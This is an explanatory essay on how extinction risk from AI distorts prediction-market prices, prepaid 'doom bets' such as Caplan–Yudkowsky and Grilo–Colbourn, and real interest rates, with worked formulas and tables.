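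The correction also requires the traders' estimate of the risk, which may differ greatly from the reader's. Suppose every trader gives AGI a 50% chance, but half the money belongs to traders who see a 60% risk of extinction from it and half to traders who see none. With the cautious traders of Wolfers and Zitzewitz's first model, the price settles at the average of the two groups' valuations, 29 and 50 cents, or about 39 cents. A reader who corrects that price using their own risk estimate of 60% gets a 62% chance of AGI, which is much too high. Using the traders' average risk of 30% gives 48%.

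In most markets, a few people who buy shares as insurance hardly move the price. As *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* explains, traders who don't care about the outcome take the other side and bring the price back.

No trader is indifferent to extinction in this way. Traders who think AGI is harmless will push the price up towards 50 cents. But if all traders agree that AGI carries a 20% risk of extinction before settlement, none of them gains by paying more than 44 cents, even if they care little about AI and are sure that the event's true chance is 50%.

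Comparing past prices with outcomes wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the example with 100 futures, AGI has arrived in 40 of the 90 futures with survivors, or 44%, which matches the market price. Survivors who checked many such markets would find the prices accurate, because nobody is left to count the futures that would show the prices were too low.

### Extinction has to come before the payout

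The correction counts only the extinction risk before traders collect. This makes a big difference for the Kalshi market, which settles as YES if OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2029. A YES holder could collect her dollar soon after the announcement. If AGI killed everyone two years later, she would have had two years to spend it. Suppose she puts the total risk at 20%, with only a quarter of it falling before she collects. Then *a* is 5%, and a price of 44% corresponds to a belief of about 45%.

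The same applies to people who lose their bets. *You can't really bet on doom* describes a hypothetical bettor who expects civilization to collapse between 2028 and 2030 and bets heavily on it. Instead, the economy booms in those years, and a rogue AI causes the collapse in 2032. The bettor was nearly right about the danger but still has to pay up in 2030, because extinction in 2032 doesn't affect a contract that has already settled.

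Most contracts on the large exchanges settle within about a year, and even worried traders usually think the risk of extinction in that time is small. In 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether China would invade Taiwan that year. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so an invasion would probably delay AGI. A trader who expects AGI to be dangerous might therefore think they are more likely to survive the year if China invades, and should pay a little extra for YES.

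The correction is tiny. Take a trader who thought there was a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2025, which was a high estimate, and a 20% chance that AGI, if built, would kill everyone by then. Her total risk of extinction was 3%. If an invasion of Taiwan would have reduced the chance of AGI to 1%, the risk would have fallen to 0.2%. The correction factor is the chance of survival given an invasion divided by the overall chance of survival, which is 0.998/0.97, or about 1.03. A share worth 9 cents based only on her probability of an invasion was therefore worth about 9.3 cents to her. The market resolved NO, as Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan in 2025?* records.

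Markets with later deadlines leave more time for extinction to happen. On 29 July 2026, Polymarket's price for an invasion by the end of 2027 was 13%, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* Suppose all its traders were extremely worried and put the chance of extinction by that date at 10%, or 2% if China invaded. The factor would be 0.98/0.90, so the 13% price would reflect a belief that the chance of an invasion was 11.9%. The traders might also be wrong that an invasion would lower the risk of extinction, since a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear.

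A later deadline ties up traders' money for longer, so they give up more interest. If savings earn 4%, a four-year contract has a 14.5-point range of prices at which neither buying "yes" nor buying "no" is expected to beat saving. Correcting a price of 44% for a 20% extinction risk moves it by less than 6 points, which is well within the width of that range. Kalshi pays 3.5% interest, which narrows the range to about 2 points, so the correction is easier to justify there.

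### When people survive but money changes

AGI could also change what money is worth to people even if everyone survives. Let *v* be the value of an extra dollar to a surviving trader if AGI has arrived, relative to its value if it hasn't. If extinction is possible only with AGI, the trader's *m* is (1 − *a*) × *v*.

There are good reasons to expect *v* to be below 1. If machines could make nearly everything cheaply and people shared the benefits widely, an extra dollar would add little to anyone's life, except to buy the few prestige goods that stay scarce. A trader who wants to spend her winnings on making AI safe could lose her use for money even sooner, since it may be too late to influence the outcome when she collects them. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that investors who expect AI to transform the economy soon may decline to bet on it, because they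 would have to enjoy their profits before money became worthless.

Another essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues the opposite. It points out that rich people today struggle to turn money into results because talented people are rare, hard to recognize and can't always be hired. If anyone could rent that talent from an AI company, a dollar would achieve more. A trader who loses her job to AI and has to live on her savings will also value an extra dollar more than she does now.

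The next table gives break-even prices for a trader who believes AGI has a 50% chance.

| Extinction risk if AGI arrives | Money worth half as much (*v* = 0.5) | No change (*v* = 1) | Money worth twice as much (*v* = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% | 62% |
| 60% | 17% | 29% | 44% |

A price of 44% could come from a trader who sees a 20% risk and expects money to keep its value, or from one who sees a 60% risk and expects survivors to need money twice as badly. If *v* were 1.25 and the risk 20%, the two effects would cancel out and the price would equal the trader's belief. So the total error could go in either direction, and correcting for extinction alone can make a price less accurate.

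An exchange could link the payout to consumer prices, which would protect traders from inflation after AGI. If prices rose by 10%, a $10,000 prize would become $11,000. But even with its purchasing power held constant, the prize would be worth much more to a person who has lost her income than to one who already has everything she wants.

This error would show up in the record, unlike the extinction error. If traders discounted their winnings because of *v* alone, survivors would see events priced at 33% happen half the time. That hardly helps with AGI itself, because AGI will arrive only once.

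### Betting on protective policies

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2026 that worried people could exploit this distortion. The economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan had challenged people who fear AI to bet on it. Lermen replied that a direct bet on extinction makes no sense for someone who expects to be dead, and he saw problems with paying the worried side in advance. He proposed buying YES on policies that would make survival more likely or at least delay the danger. His examples were a federal moratorium on data centers before 2030, an agreement between the United States and China on the most advanced AI, and a federal AI safety law.

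Someone who bets that the policy will pass gets her winnings in a world where she expects to live, or to live longer, and loses her stake in a world where she would have had less use for the money.

Suppose a trader gives a moratorium a 20% chance of passing. She puts the risk of extinction before settlement at 5% if it passes and 40% if it fails. Her *m* is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and her break-even price is 28 cents. A trader who agrees about the 20% but sees no danger from AI would sell her a share at 25 cents, expecting to make 5 cents on average. She expects to lose an average of 5 cents over all futures, but to gain an average of about 3 cents over those she survives.

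Lermen calls this an edge, and in this sense it is one, although the YES buyer knows nothing about the moratorium that the seller doesn't. She also doesn't need a counterparty who is enthusiastic about AI. Anyone who thinks the moratorium will fail can take the other side, though Lermen notes that people who hope to own galaxies soon after AI surpasses humans would have their own reason to buy NO.

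A small Manifold market, *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, gives some idea of how much a trader should pay for a share on an effective international moratorium by 2035. In September 2025, the moratorium stood at 17%, AI winter (a long slump in AI progress) at 33%, and benign superintelligence at 27%. Because the question assumes survival, a trader who accepted these prices would pay at least 17 cents for the share, however likely she thought extinction was. She might pay more, because a moratorium could exist without being the main reason people survived.

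One of several objections from readers of Lermen's proposal was that money may be most useful when policy is only half successful. If excellent policies pass, the danger is over and there is little left to fund, and if nothing comes close to passing, money can't help. In between, more work could change the outcome, so a donor may not know which side of the bet to take. Lermen answered that he meant the value of money for buying things for oneself. That answers the objection for traders who would spend their winnings on themselves, but many of the people most worried about AI would want to give theirs to safety work.

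Even for a selfish trader, a successful policy could lower the value of money. A moratorium might give researchers time to make highly capable AI safe, which could make the world so rich that she hardly needs the payout. In the example above, her advantage disappears if a dollar after a moratorium is worth less to her than about 63% of a dollar without one.

She also needs to know whether the policy is associated with lower risk. Politicians may pass an AI safety law because they have been careful for years, or because AI has just done something terrifying. To price the share, she only needs to know whether people are more likely to survive in the worlds where the law passes, whether or not the law is the cause. Anyone using such prices to choose a policy needs to know the effect of the law itself. Dynomight warns in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets can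 mislead in the same ways as observational studies, which compare groups that may have differed from the start.

Another reader pointed out that the strategy makes the price less accurate for everyone else. If many worried people pay 28 cents for a share in a moratorium they think is 20% likely, the price overstates the chance of a moratorium. The reader wondered whether one could estimate how likely traders thought doom was by measuring that overstatement across many policies. This would fail for extinction before settlement, because records would exist only where people survived, and there the prices would look accurate. It might work if traders paid extra because they expected to live longer after collecting, but one would still have to separate that effect from everything else that changes the value of money.

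Others rejected the demand for a bet, arguing that many people feared nuclear war without rearranging their finances around it, and that nobody thinks they were insincere. One reader doubted that even a perfect bet would change the minds of those demanding it.

A worried person who bets $100 that a moratorium will happen gains a reason to campaign for it, but gives whoever takes the other side of the bet a reason to campaign against it. She also can't spend that $100 on the campaign until the market settles.

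## Betting on extinction with payment in advance

All the bets described so far pay the winner at the end, which is no use to someone who expects to be dead by then. Two people can avoid this problem by having the optimist, who expects humanity to survive, pay the pessimist today. The pessimist can spend the money before the deadline, and pays back a larger sum only if people are still alive then.

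The economist Garett Jones suggested betting with payment in advance on Econlib (2012), for people who expected disasters such as a collapse of the US government's finances. He called the bet an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist who sells it collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. In his example, the pessimist takes $1 and promises to pay $2 in 12 years, or perhaps $4 if she has no collateral. Those amounts are equivalent to yearly interest rates of 5.9% and 12.2%. Jones thought the hard part would be convincing the other person that the pessimist would repay.

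Some years earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed a similar bet in gold, in which the person expecting the later apocalypse pays one ounce a year from 2010 to 2020 and receives two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. The economist Robin Hanson objected that a market in such contracts would only reproduce interest rates, which already reflect what people will give up today for money later. In *Betting on bad futures*, a discussion of Jones's post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote that he should have conceded the point at once. Another participant concluded that the way to bet on the world ending soon is to borrow money, and the way to bet against it is to lend.

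### Three bets

Caplan (2017) announced the best-known prepaid bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He sent Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI not aligned with human interests ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date.

In 2024, Vasco Grilo made a much larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). He had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause and wanted more money to give to it. He approached Greg Colbourn, an investor who thought that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction was one in ten million a year.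 Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or a charity of his choice in January 2028.

Colbourn then made a smaller bet with Caplan. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250 and will get $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. He also wrote that nobody else had offered to take Yudkowsky's side in the nine years since the first bet.

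If the pessimist owes *k* times the original payment after *T* years, the optimist's yearly return is *k*^(1/*T*) − 1. In all three bets *k* is 2, so the yearly return depends only on the bet's length.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed if humanity survives | Length | Yearly return above inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years | 20.8% |
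| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | 3.70 years | 20.6% |

The period in the last row starts on 21 April 2026, when Caplan announced the bet on his blog, *Bet On It*. Doubling his money would return 19% a year even over a full four years.

### What the optimist's side reveals

An optimist who would otherwise save the money should compare two amounts, both of which matter only if humanity survives. One is what her savings would have grown to. The other is the repayment, multiplied by the chance *c* that the pessimist actually makes it. She gains from the bet if

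*c* × *k* > (1 + *r*)^*T*

The chance of doom is missing from this condition, as it was when a trader compared a NO share with savings.

Grilo did this calculation before he agreed. He keeps his investments in a global stock fund, and stocks have returned about 5% a year above inflation since 1900. At that rate, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 in 3.67 years. Colbourn owed €20,000, so Grilo needed to receive only 60% of that on average, and he expected to receive 90%. He also had to assume that a donation to animal charities would do about as much good in 2028 as in 2024. He did not need his estimate of one in ten million. An investor with the same alternatives who put the chance of doom by 2028 at 40% would also have needed 60%.

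In 2017, Caplan called his bet with Yudkowsky "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", since at that rate he could double his money without the bet. He also said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect if the world ended, whatever the cause.

With Grilo's 5% return, Caplan would have had to be 94% sure that Yudkowsky would repay him in 2030, while 60% is enough for the bet with Colbourn. Caplan rightly calls the second bet "a much better deal", but it is better because it is shorter. His writing shows obvious contempt for the idea of AI doom, but his willingness to lend at 20.6% is not evidence of that contempt.

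### What the pessimist's side reveals

Suppose a pessimist receives €10,000, spends it, and will owe €20,000 at the deadline if humanity survives. Suppose also that she cares as much about a euro at the deadline as about one today. If she puts the chance of extinction at 60%, she expects to repay €8,000 on average, for a gain of €2,000. At 30%, she expects to repay €14,000, for a loss of €4,000. She breaks even at 50%.

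In general, she gains if

*p* > 1 − 1 / (*k* × *d*)

where *d*, as before, is the value to her of an extra euro at the deadline, if humanity survives, relative to one today. With *k* at 2 and *d* at 1, this gives the 50% threshold.

People with moderate fears usually can't find terms that suit both sides. If a pessimist believes the chance of doom is 20% and *d* is 1, she should agree to repay at most 1.25 times what she receives. Over 3.67 years, an optimist with Grilo's alternatives and a 90% chance of being repaid needs at least 1.33 times what he pays her. They can agree only if the pessimist puts the chance of doom above about 25%.

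A longer bet doesn't solve this for someone who thinks the yearly risk is small and constant, because the optimist's alternative investments keep growing too. Even if repayment were certain, an optimist who could earn 5% a year elsewhere couldn't agree on terms with a pessimist who put the yearly risk below 4.8%. Many people would consider a 1% yearly risk of extinction an emergency, but it is too low for this kind of bet to work.

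A prepaid bet can be harder to interpret when repayment depends on more than the world's survival. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human interests and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, he expects to gain if he thinks the chance of both is below 1%. He might think so because he believes such an AI would almost certainly destroy the world, but someone who thought nobody would ever build one should also take the $10.

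### The bank as a rival

The 50% threshold compares the bet with doing nothing. A pessimist who wants money now could also go to a bank.

In a comment to Caplan, the economist Scott Sumner asked what made the bet more than a loan, and whether he would still owe the bank for his house after the end of the world. He wouldn't, so extinction cancels an ordinary debt just as it cancels the debt to Caplan. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* gives the example of $100 now for $200 in ten years, which has the same cash flows as a loan at 7.18% a year on which the borrower pays nothing until the ten years are up.

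Commenting on Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn had therefore made a bad bet. Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI, and repaid about 15,000 in four years. If everyone died, he would repay nothing either way, and if they survived, he would be at least 5,000 better off with the loan. That is true whether he thinks the chance of doom is 1% or 99%. A pessimist who can choose between a bet and a loan should take the cheaper one, so her belief doesn't affect the choice either.

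This argument works only if a bank will lend to her. Colbourn replied that banks had turned him down because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose the collateral. At 15%, a debt of €10,000 would grow to about €16,700 over the length of Grilo's bet, which is still less than €20,000 plus inflation. But Grilo didn't ask for collateral, and a borrower should expect to pay more for an unsecured loan.

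Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, came to the same conclusion as Stein-Perlman about his own finances in *How can I bet on short timelines*. He thought there was a 50% chance that the world would pass a point of no return by 2030, after which money would be useless to him. Even if someone paid him in advance, he wrote, he would do better with a low-interest loan. Andy Jones pointed out in reply that lenders won't offer an individual much more than the collateral is worth, because the borrower might not repay.

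Grilo answered objections like Stein-Perlman's by arguing that a pessimist should borrow from banks until the next loan would cost as much as the bet, and then take the bet as well. So a pessimist who accepts a return of 21% may have run out of cheaper credit, and what we can infer about her belief depends on whether she has.

### Why Colbourn accepted

By Grilo's account, Colbourn's median date for human extinction was a little after January 2028, so he put the chance of extinction before repayment slightly below the 50% threshold. At 48%, for example, he would expect to repay €10,400 for the €10,000 that PauseAI received. An observer who inferred from the bet that he put the chance above 50% would have been close, but partly by luck, because his main reasons for accepting had little to do with the threshold.

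He told other commenters that "the major motivation is signalling". He had already offered similar bets of up to $250,000, and thought that a small one would attract little attention because Yudkowsky's already existed. He would have preferred to bet against somebody who wanted faster AI development and dismissed the danger altogether, rather than Grilo, who came from his own circle.

Colbourn also thought that a sum of money for PauseAI was worth far more in 2024 than double that sum in 2028, so his *d* was less than one half. With *k* at 2, the threshold is zero, and the bet would be worth taking even if he thought the chance of doom before 2028 was tiny. He might, for instance, have expected governments to make the important decisions about AI before 2028 and the disaster to come much later.

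Finally, Colbourn expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double if humanity survived. Grilo's payment gave PauseAI the money without Colbourn having to sell any of them. If they more than doubled after inflation, he could repay the €20,000 and keep a profit. An investor who had never heard of AI risk might accept the bet for this reason alone.

One commenter complained that bets people make at a loss to publicize a cause are less useful as evidence of what they believe. This seems right, and it applies to the first bet too. Yudkowsky wrote under Caplan's announcement that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the AI program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan had won all of his bets, so Yudkowsky asked him to bet that the world would survive, in the joking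 hope that Caplan's luck would save it. He warned that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He also could have accepted the bet while thinking the probability of extinction was well below 50%, because 5.5% above inflation is a reasonable rate for a 13-year unsecured loan.

### Setting the repayment aside

Optimists want to know where the repayment will come from. The pessimist could put the money in an account that neither side can touch until the deadline, but she would then receive €10,000 and lock up €20,000. That would leave her with €10,000 less to spend before the extinction she expects than if she had never bet. Yudkowsky and others raised this objection with Colbourn in the discussion of Grilo's bet: if he had the money to lock up, he could give half of it directly to PauseAI and keep the rest.

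Colbourn answered that he saw about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years and planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway. This weakens the objection, because he would be pledging money he didn't mean to spend, but he could still have made the donation from those savings. The bet's remaining advantage is that his savings stay invested. He would lose that advantage if the collateral had to be cash.

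A house is better collateral, because its owner can live in it or rent it out until the deadline. Colbourn offered a rental property, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He also considered an automated contract on a blockchain, but it would have required him to lock up far more cryptocurrency than he owed, in case its price fell.

The pessimist can also repay from later earnings instead of setting money aside. This suits someone with a steady salary, but such a person can usually get a bank loan.

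### Whether the pessimist will repay

A pessimist who is sure that the world will end has little reason to save money to repay the bet, so more sincere pessimists are worse credit risks. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that belief in an imminent apocalypse is itself a reason not to lend to someone. Optimists will ask for a higher return to cover this risk, which makes the bet less attractive to pessimists who do intend to pay.

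A commenter called Sasha took this argument further under Grilo's post, arguing that someone who expects extinction within four years and thinks money could help prevent it might reasonably spend everything, and worry about their reputation only in the unlikely event that they survive. Sasha thought nobody should accept such a bet from a person who reasoned this way. Colbourn replied that he put the chance of doom at about 60%, and that even at 90% he would reject this attitude, since people grabbing short-term gains at everyone else's expense had created the danger. He said he valued his public reputation more than the sums at stake. Grilo expected the world in 2027 to look about as safe as it did in 2024, and so expected Colbourn to be no more desperate than before.

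Doubts about repayment also affect the pessimist's threshold. If she thinks she is only 60% likely to pay when the money is due, and doesn't mind defaulting, she expects to repay 1.2 times what she received if humanity survives. Her threshold falls from 50% to 17%. The optimist with Grilo's alternatives still breaks even.

Small, long bets can also fail because the parties forget about them. One of Caplan's readers thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember to settle in 2030.

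In 2025 Colbourn made another agreement that deals with some of these problems. bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, describes giving $5,000 to PauseAI US. In return Colbourn promised bruce $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, as long as more than a billion humans were alive on each date. The return is again about 21% a year. The first instalment would return 62.5% of the donation after 16 months, so bruce would find out early whether Colbourn was keeping his promise. They wrote the agreement as a deed of gift, though bruce warns that this doesn't guarantee a court would enforce it.

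The billion-person condition also makes the optimist's belief matter a little. If a catastrophe left half a billion people alive, the donor might be one of them and would miss the money.

### Whether the last years are a good time to spend

Prepayment helps a pessimist only if she has something worth buying. Kokotajlo wrote that he had enough money for his research but lacked knowledge and help, which he didn't think he could buy. Only a very large sum would have made much difference to him. Extra money today is worth little to someone in that position, so *d* could be well above 1. If *d* is 1.5, she should refuse a bet that requires her to repay double unless she puts the chance of doom above 67%, so her refusal doesn't show that she is secretly confident of survival.

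Kokotajlo suggested betting with work. He would ask capable people who expected AI to develop more slowly than he did to act as if he were right for the next five years, and in exchange he would act as if they were right afterwards. Like a prepaid bet, this gives the pessimist what he wants first, but it would be even harder to enforce.

### An experiment without repayment

*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) tested a way to pay in advance that doesn't depend on the pessimist's honesty. The participants were followers of Harold Camping, a Christian radio host. He had predicted that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and leave everyone else to five months of horror. If he was right, money would be worthless to his followers after that date, whether or not they were saved.

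In the two weeks before Harold Camping's predicted Judgment Day, researchers offered 23 of his followers a choice between $5 right away and a larger sum four weeks later. They made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect the end of the world but don't claim to know the date. A typical Adventist would wait for $7. Of Camping's followers, 22 preferred the $5 to any later sum up to $500, and the other wanted at least $200 to wait.

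The Adventists' answers show how much people discount money just because they have to wait for it. At their rate, $500 in four weeks is worth about $357 today to someone who is sure the world will continue. A follower who prefers $5 today must think the chance that the world will continue is at most 5/357, or 1.4%, and so must give the prophecy a probability of at least 98.6%.

The participants chose in private and had nothing to repay, so signalling and credit risk can't explain the result as they might in Colbourn's case. A similar offer to people who fear AI would still be less informative, because anyone with savings could choose $200 in 2030 over $100 today and spend $100 of those savings in the meantime. If the world ended, they would have lost nothing by waiting. Camping's followers could have done this too, but few people would think of it for $5, whereas people who have spent years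 arguing about bets on doom probably would.

### A checklist

Two people who want to make a prepaid bet should agree on the following points before any money changes hands.

- **The event.** Yudkowsky's terms say that Caplan wins if AI under someone's control ends the world on purpose, a victory he won't be able to enjoy. It is more useful to decide what happens after a disaster with survivors, for example by setting a minimum population as bruce did.
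- **The amount.** Prices could change a great deal if AI transforms the economy, so the repayment should follow a price index. Yudkowsky and Caplan also agreed to choose another index if the official one became unreliable. bruce suggests a repayment linked to the stock market as an alternative.
- **The source of the repayment.** The pessimist should be able to name income or property that will cover the debt without sitting idle until then.
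- **Death and disputes.** Yudkowsky's main heir takes over his debt only if the inheritance is worth more than $200. Grilo named a charity to receive the money if he died. A third party whom both sides trust should settle any disagreement.
- **The law.** A court could treat the contract as gambling, or as a loan with illegally high interest, so for a large sum both sides need a lawyer where the pessimist lives.

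A reader who wants to know what the pessimist in such a bet believes can first convert the terms into a yearly return above inflation, then compare that with the cheapest loan she could have taken on similar security. If the bet costs more, the difference is roughly what she paid for publicity. For Colbourn, compared with a crypto loan at 15%, that was at least €3,300, minus the value to him of not risking his collateral.

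If she had no cheaper loan, the threshold formula applies, but only with a realistic *d*. An observer needs to know what she did with the money and how much more she could do with it now than at the deadline. The stake should also be large relative to her wealth, since almost anyone can afford to lose $250 to make a point. The optimist's signature also indicates how far he trusts her to pay.

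## Looking for the belief in saving, borrowing and asset prices

Few people will make a prepaid bet on human extinction, but almost everyone with an income decides how much of it to save. Someone who expects humanity to die out has less reason to save and more reason to spend or borrow. One such person wouldn't change interest rates, but if millions of people expected the same, lenders would become scarce and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Economists have therefore looked for the fear of extinction in the bond market, which is far bigger than any prediction market and doesn't need anyone to confirm that extinction has happened.

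### What a yearly risk adds to the interest rate

The rate to watch is the real interest rate, which is the yearly return on a safe loan after inflation. Write *r* for it, and *h* for the chance that humanity goes extinct within the year. A saver who lends a dollar today gets back 1 + *r* dollars in a year, but she will be alive to spend them only with probability 1 − *h*. If she would lend at 2% in a world without this risk, the lowest rate she will now accept is given by

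(1 − *h*)(1 + *r*) = 1.02

At a yearly risk of 1% she needs a return of 3.0%, and at 5% she needs 7.4%. If every saver shares her belief and total spending in each year stays the same, each percentage point of yearly risk adds slightly more than a point to the market rate. In practice, lower saving would also reduce investment and slow growth, so the rate would rise somewhat less.

| Belief shared by all savers | Yearly risk | Real rate, if 2% without the risk |
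| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% by the end of 2100 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| About 10% within ten years | 1% | 3.0% |
| About 40% within ten years | 5% | 7.4% |
| 90% within ten years | 21% | 28% |

Even if every saver agreed with Manifold's price of 14% for doom before 2100, nobody could tell from interest rates, because ordinary movements would hide the effect. The ten-year real rate in the United States rose by more than 0.2 points between 6 and 16 November 2026, from 2.63% to 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). A fear of extinction can be detected in interest rates only if many savers share it and expect the danger fairly soon.

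### Fast growth has the same effect

People also save less if they expect to be much richer later. Economists combine the two motives in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the risk of dying, *g* is the growth rate of their spending, and *σ* measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The paper uses 30% as a benchmark for growth if humans keep control of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

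A safe bond pays the same amount in every future, so its price today depends on the average value of a dollar to savers across those futures. A dollar would be worth nothing to them if humanity were extinct, and little if they were very rich. Suppose savers see a 20% chance that AI will make everyone ten times richer within ten years, and they value each doubling of their spending equally. A dollar would be worth a tenth as much to them if that happened, so the average falls from 1 to 0.82. An 18% chance of extinction would lower it by the same amount. Either belief adds about 2 percentage points to the ten-year interest rate.

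*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) presents a model in which "doom" and "bliss", a world with no scarcity, have identical effects on asset prices. A high real interest rate alone could therefore never show that investors fear extinction. A low rate seems more useful, because it is evidence that investors expect neither outcome.

### The argument from low rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in an online essay in January 2023. Many people who expect transformative AI soon say that it will bring either extinction or enormous growth. The prospect of either should push up long-term real interest rates, which were low. In the United States, the 10-year and 30-year real rates both ended 2022 at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of −2.4%. No real rate in their data had gone above 5%.

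They saw two possible explanations. Investors might be right that transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years. Or investors might be badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or make money by betting that rates would rise.

There is decent evidence that growth and real interest rates go together. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates have tended to come before ten years of fast growth, though the ten-year periods overlap and the four economies move together. Chow and colleagues also used professional inflation forecasts to estimate real rates for 89 countries, and again found higher rates where forecasters expected faster growth. They have no such evidence for extinction, because nobody has a record of how the risk has changed over time.

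The argument has changed little since then. According to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), the latest version, from June 2026, still finds that real rates over the medium term rise with expected growth. In an interview from 31 March, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms and far below what 30% growth would imply. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% instead of the usual 2% or 3%.

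### Real rates at the end of 2026

Rates have gone up again since that interview. The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield directly measures the real rate. The ten-year yield was 2.36% on 13 July 2026, against a long-term average of 0.99%, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reports that it was 2.95% by early December.

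If fear of extinction explained the whole rise from 1.6% at the end of 2022, savers would now put the extra risk of extinction at about 1.3% a year, or 12% over ten years. But there are more ordinary explanations for the rise. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three models in which higher expected short-term rates account for much of this year's rise in ten-year yields. Those expectations may be partly due to AI, because companies are borrowing huge sums to build data centers, and heavy borrowing raises interest rates even if nobody fears extinction. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will reach $7.6 trillion over the next five years.

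If the real rate would be zero without any risk of extinction, the current rate of 2.95% implies that savers see a yearly risk of 2.9%, or 25% over ten years. The rate without that risk could be lower than zero, since the ten-year rate was below −1% in March 2022. Starting from −1%, the ten-year risk would be 32%. So if savers act on their beliefs, it is hard to square today's rates with a general belief that humanity will probably be dead by 2036. But the rates are compatible with a belief in a ten-year risk of 25% or even 32%, which many people would consider alarming.

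Real interest rates put a similar limit on how much growth investors can be expecting. Chow and colleagues fitted a line to the historical data, though they warned readers not to take it too seriously. On that line, a real rate of 1.6% corresponds to average growth of 2.6% over the following ten years. A rate of 2.95% corresponds to growth of about 4%, which would be excellent for a decade but would not amount to a second industrial revolution.

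### Fears that lower the rate

These limits could be too low, because some fears make people save more. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves everyone's spending but leaves the government able to repay its debts. Survivors who value each doubling of spending equally would value an extra dollar twice as much as before. A 1% chance of this raises the average value of a future dollar from 1 to 1.01, so the real interest rate falls by about one percentage point.

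Now suppose savers fear this disaster and also see a 1% yearly chance of extinction. The average is 0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1, so the real rate is 2%, the same as if they feared neither. Someone who expects AI to cause either extinction or a terrible war that people survive might therefore have no effect on interest rates.

Uncertainty about growth works in the same direction. If growth follows a bell curve, the Ramsey rule gains another term:

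*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ* − Var/(2*σ*²)

Var is the variance of growth, which measures how far growth could stray from what people expect. With *σ* at 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points takes 2 points off the rate. AI could plausibly both raise expected growth and make it more uncertain, and the two effects would partly cancel.

Fast growth may not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues discuss two cases where growth leaves rates unchanged. In the first, AI keeps inventing new things that people want to buy, so an extra dollar may stay just as valuable to them however rich they become. In the second, people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, so growth that raises everyone's spending equally doesn't change the comparison.

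Neither case weakens the link between extinction and interest rates, because nobody would be alive to use the new products. If the objections are right, low rates are weaker evidence about whether safe AI is coming, but a sharp rise would be stronger evidence that extinction is.

### Bond yields around new AI models

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes instead. If investors thought AI would make little difference to the wider economy, US government bond yields shouldn't move when a company releases a new model. In their first study, from July 2025, they found that yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024.

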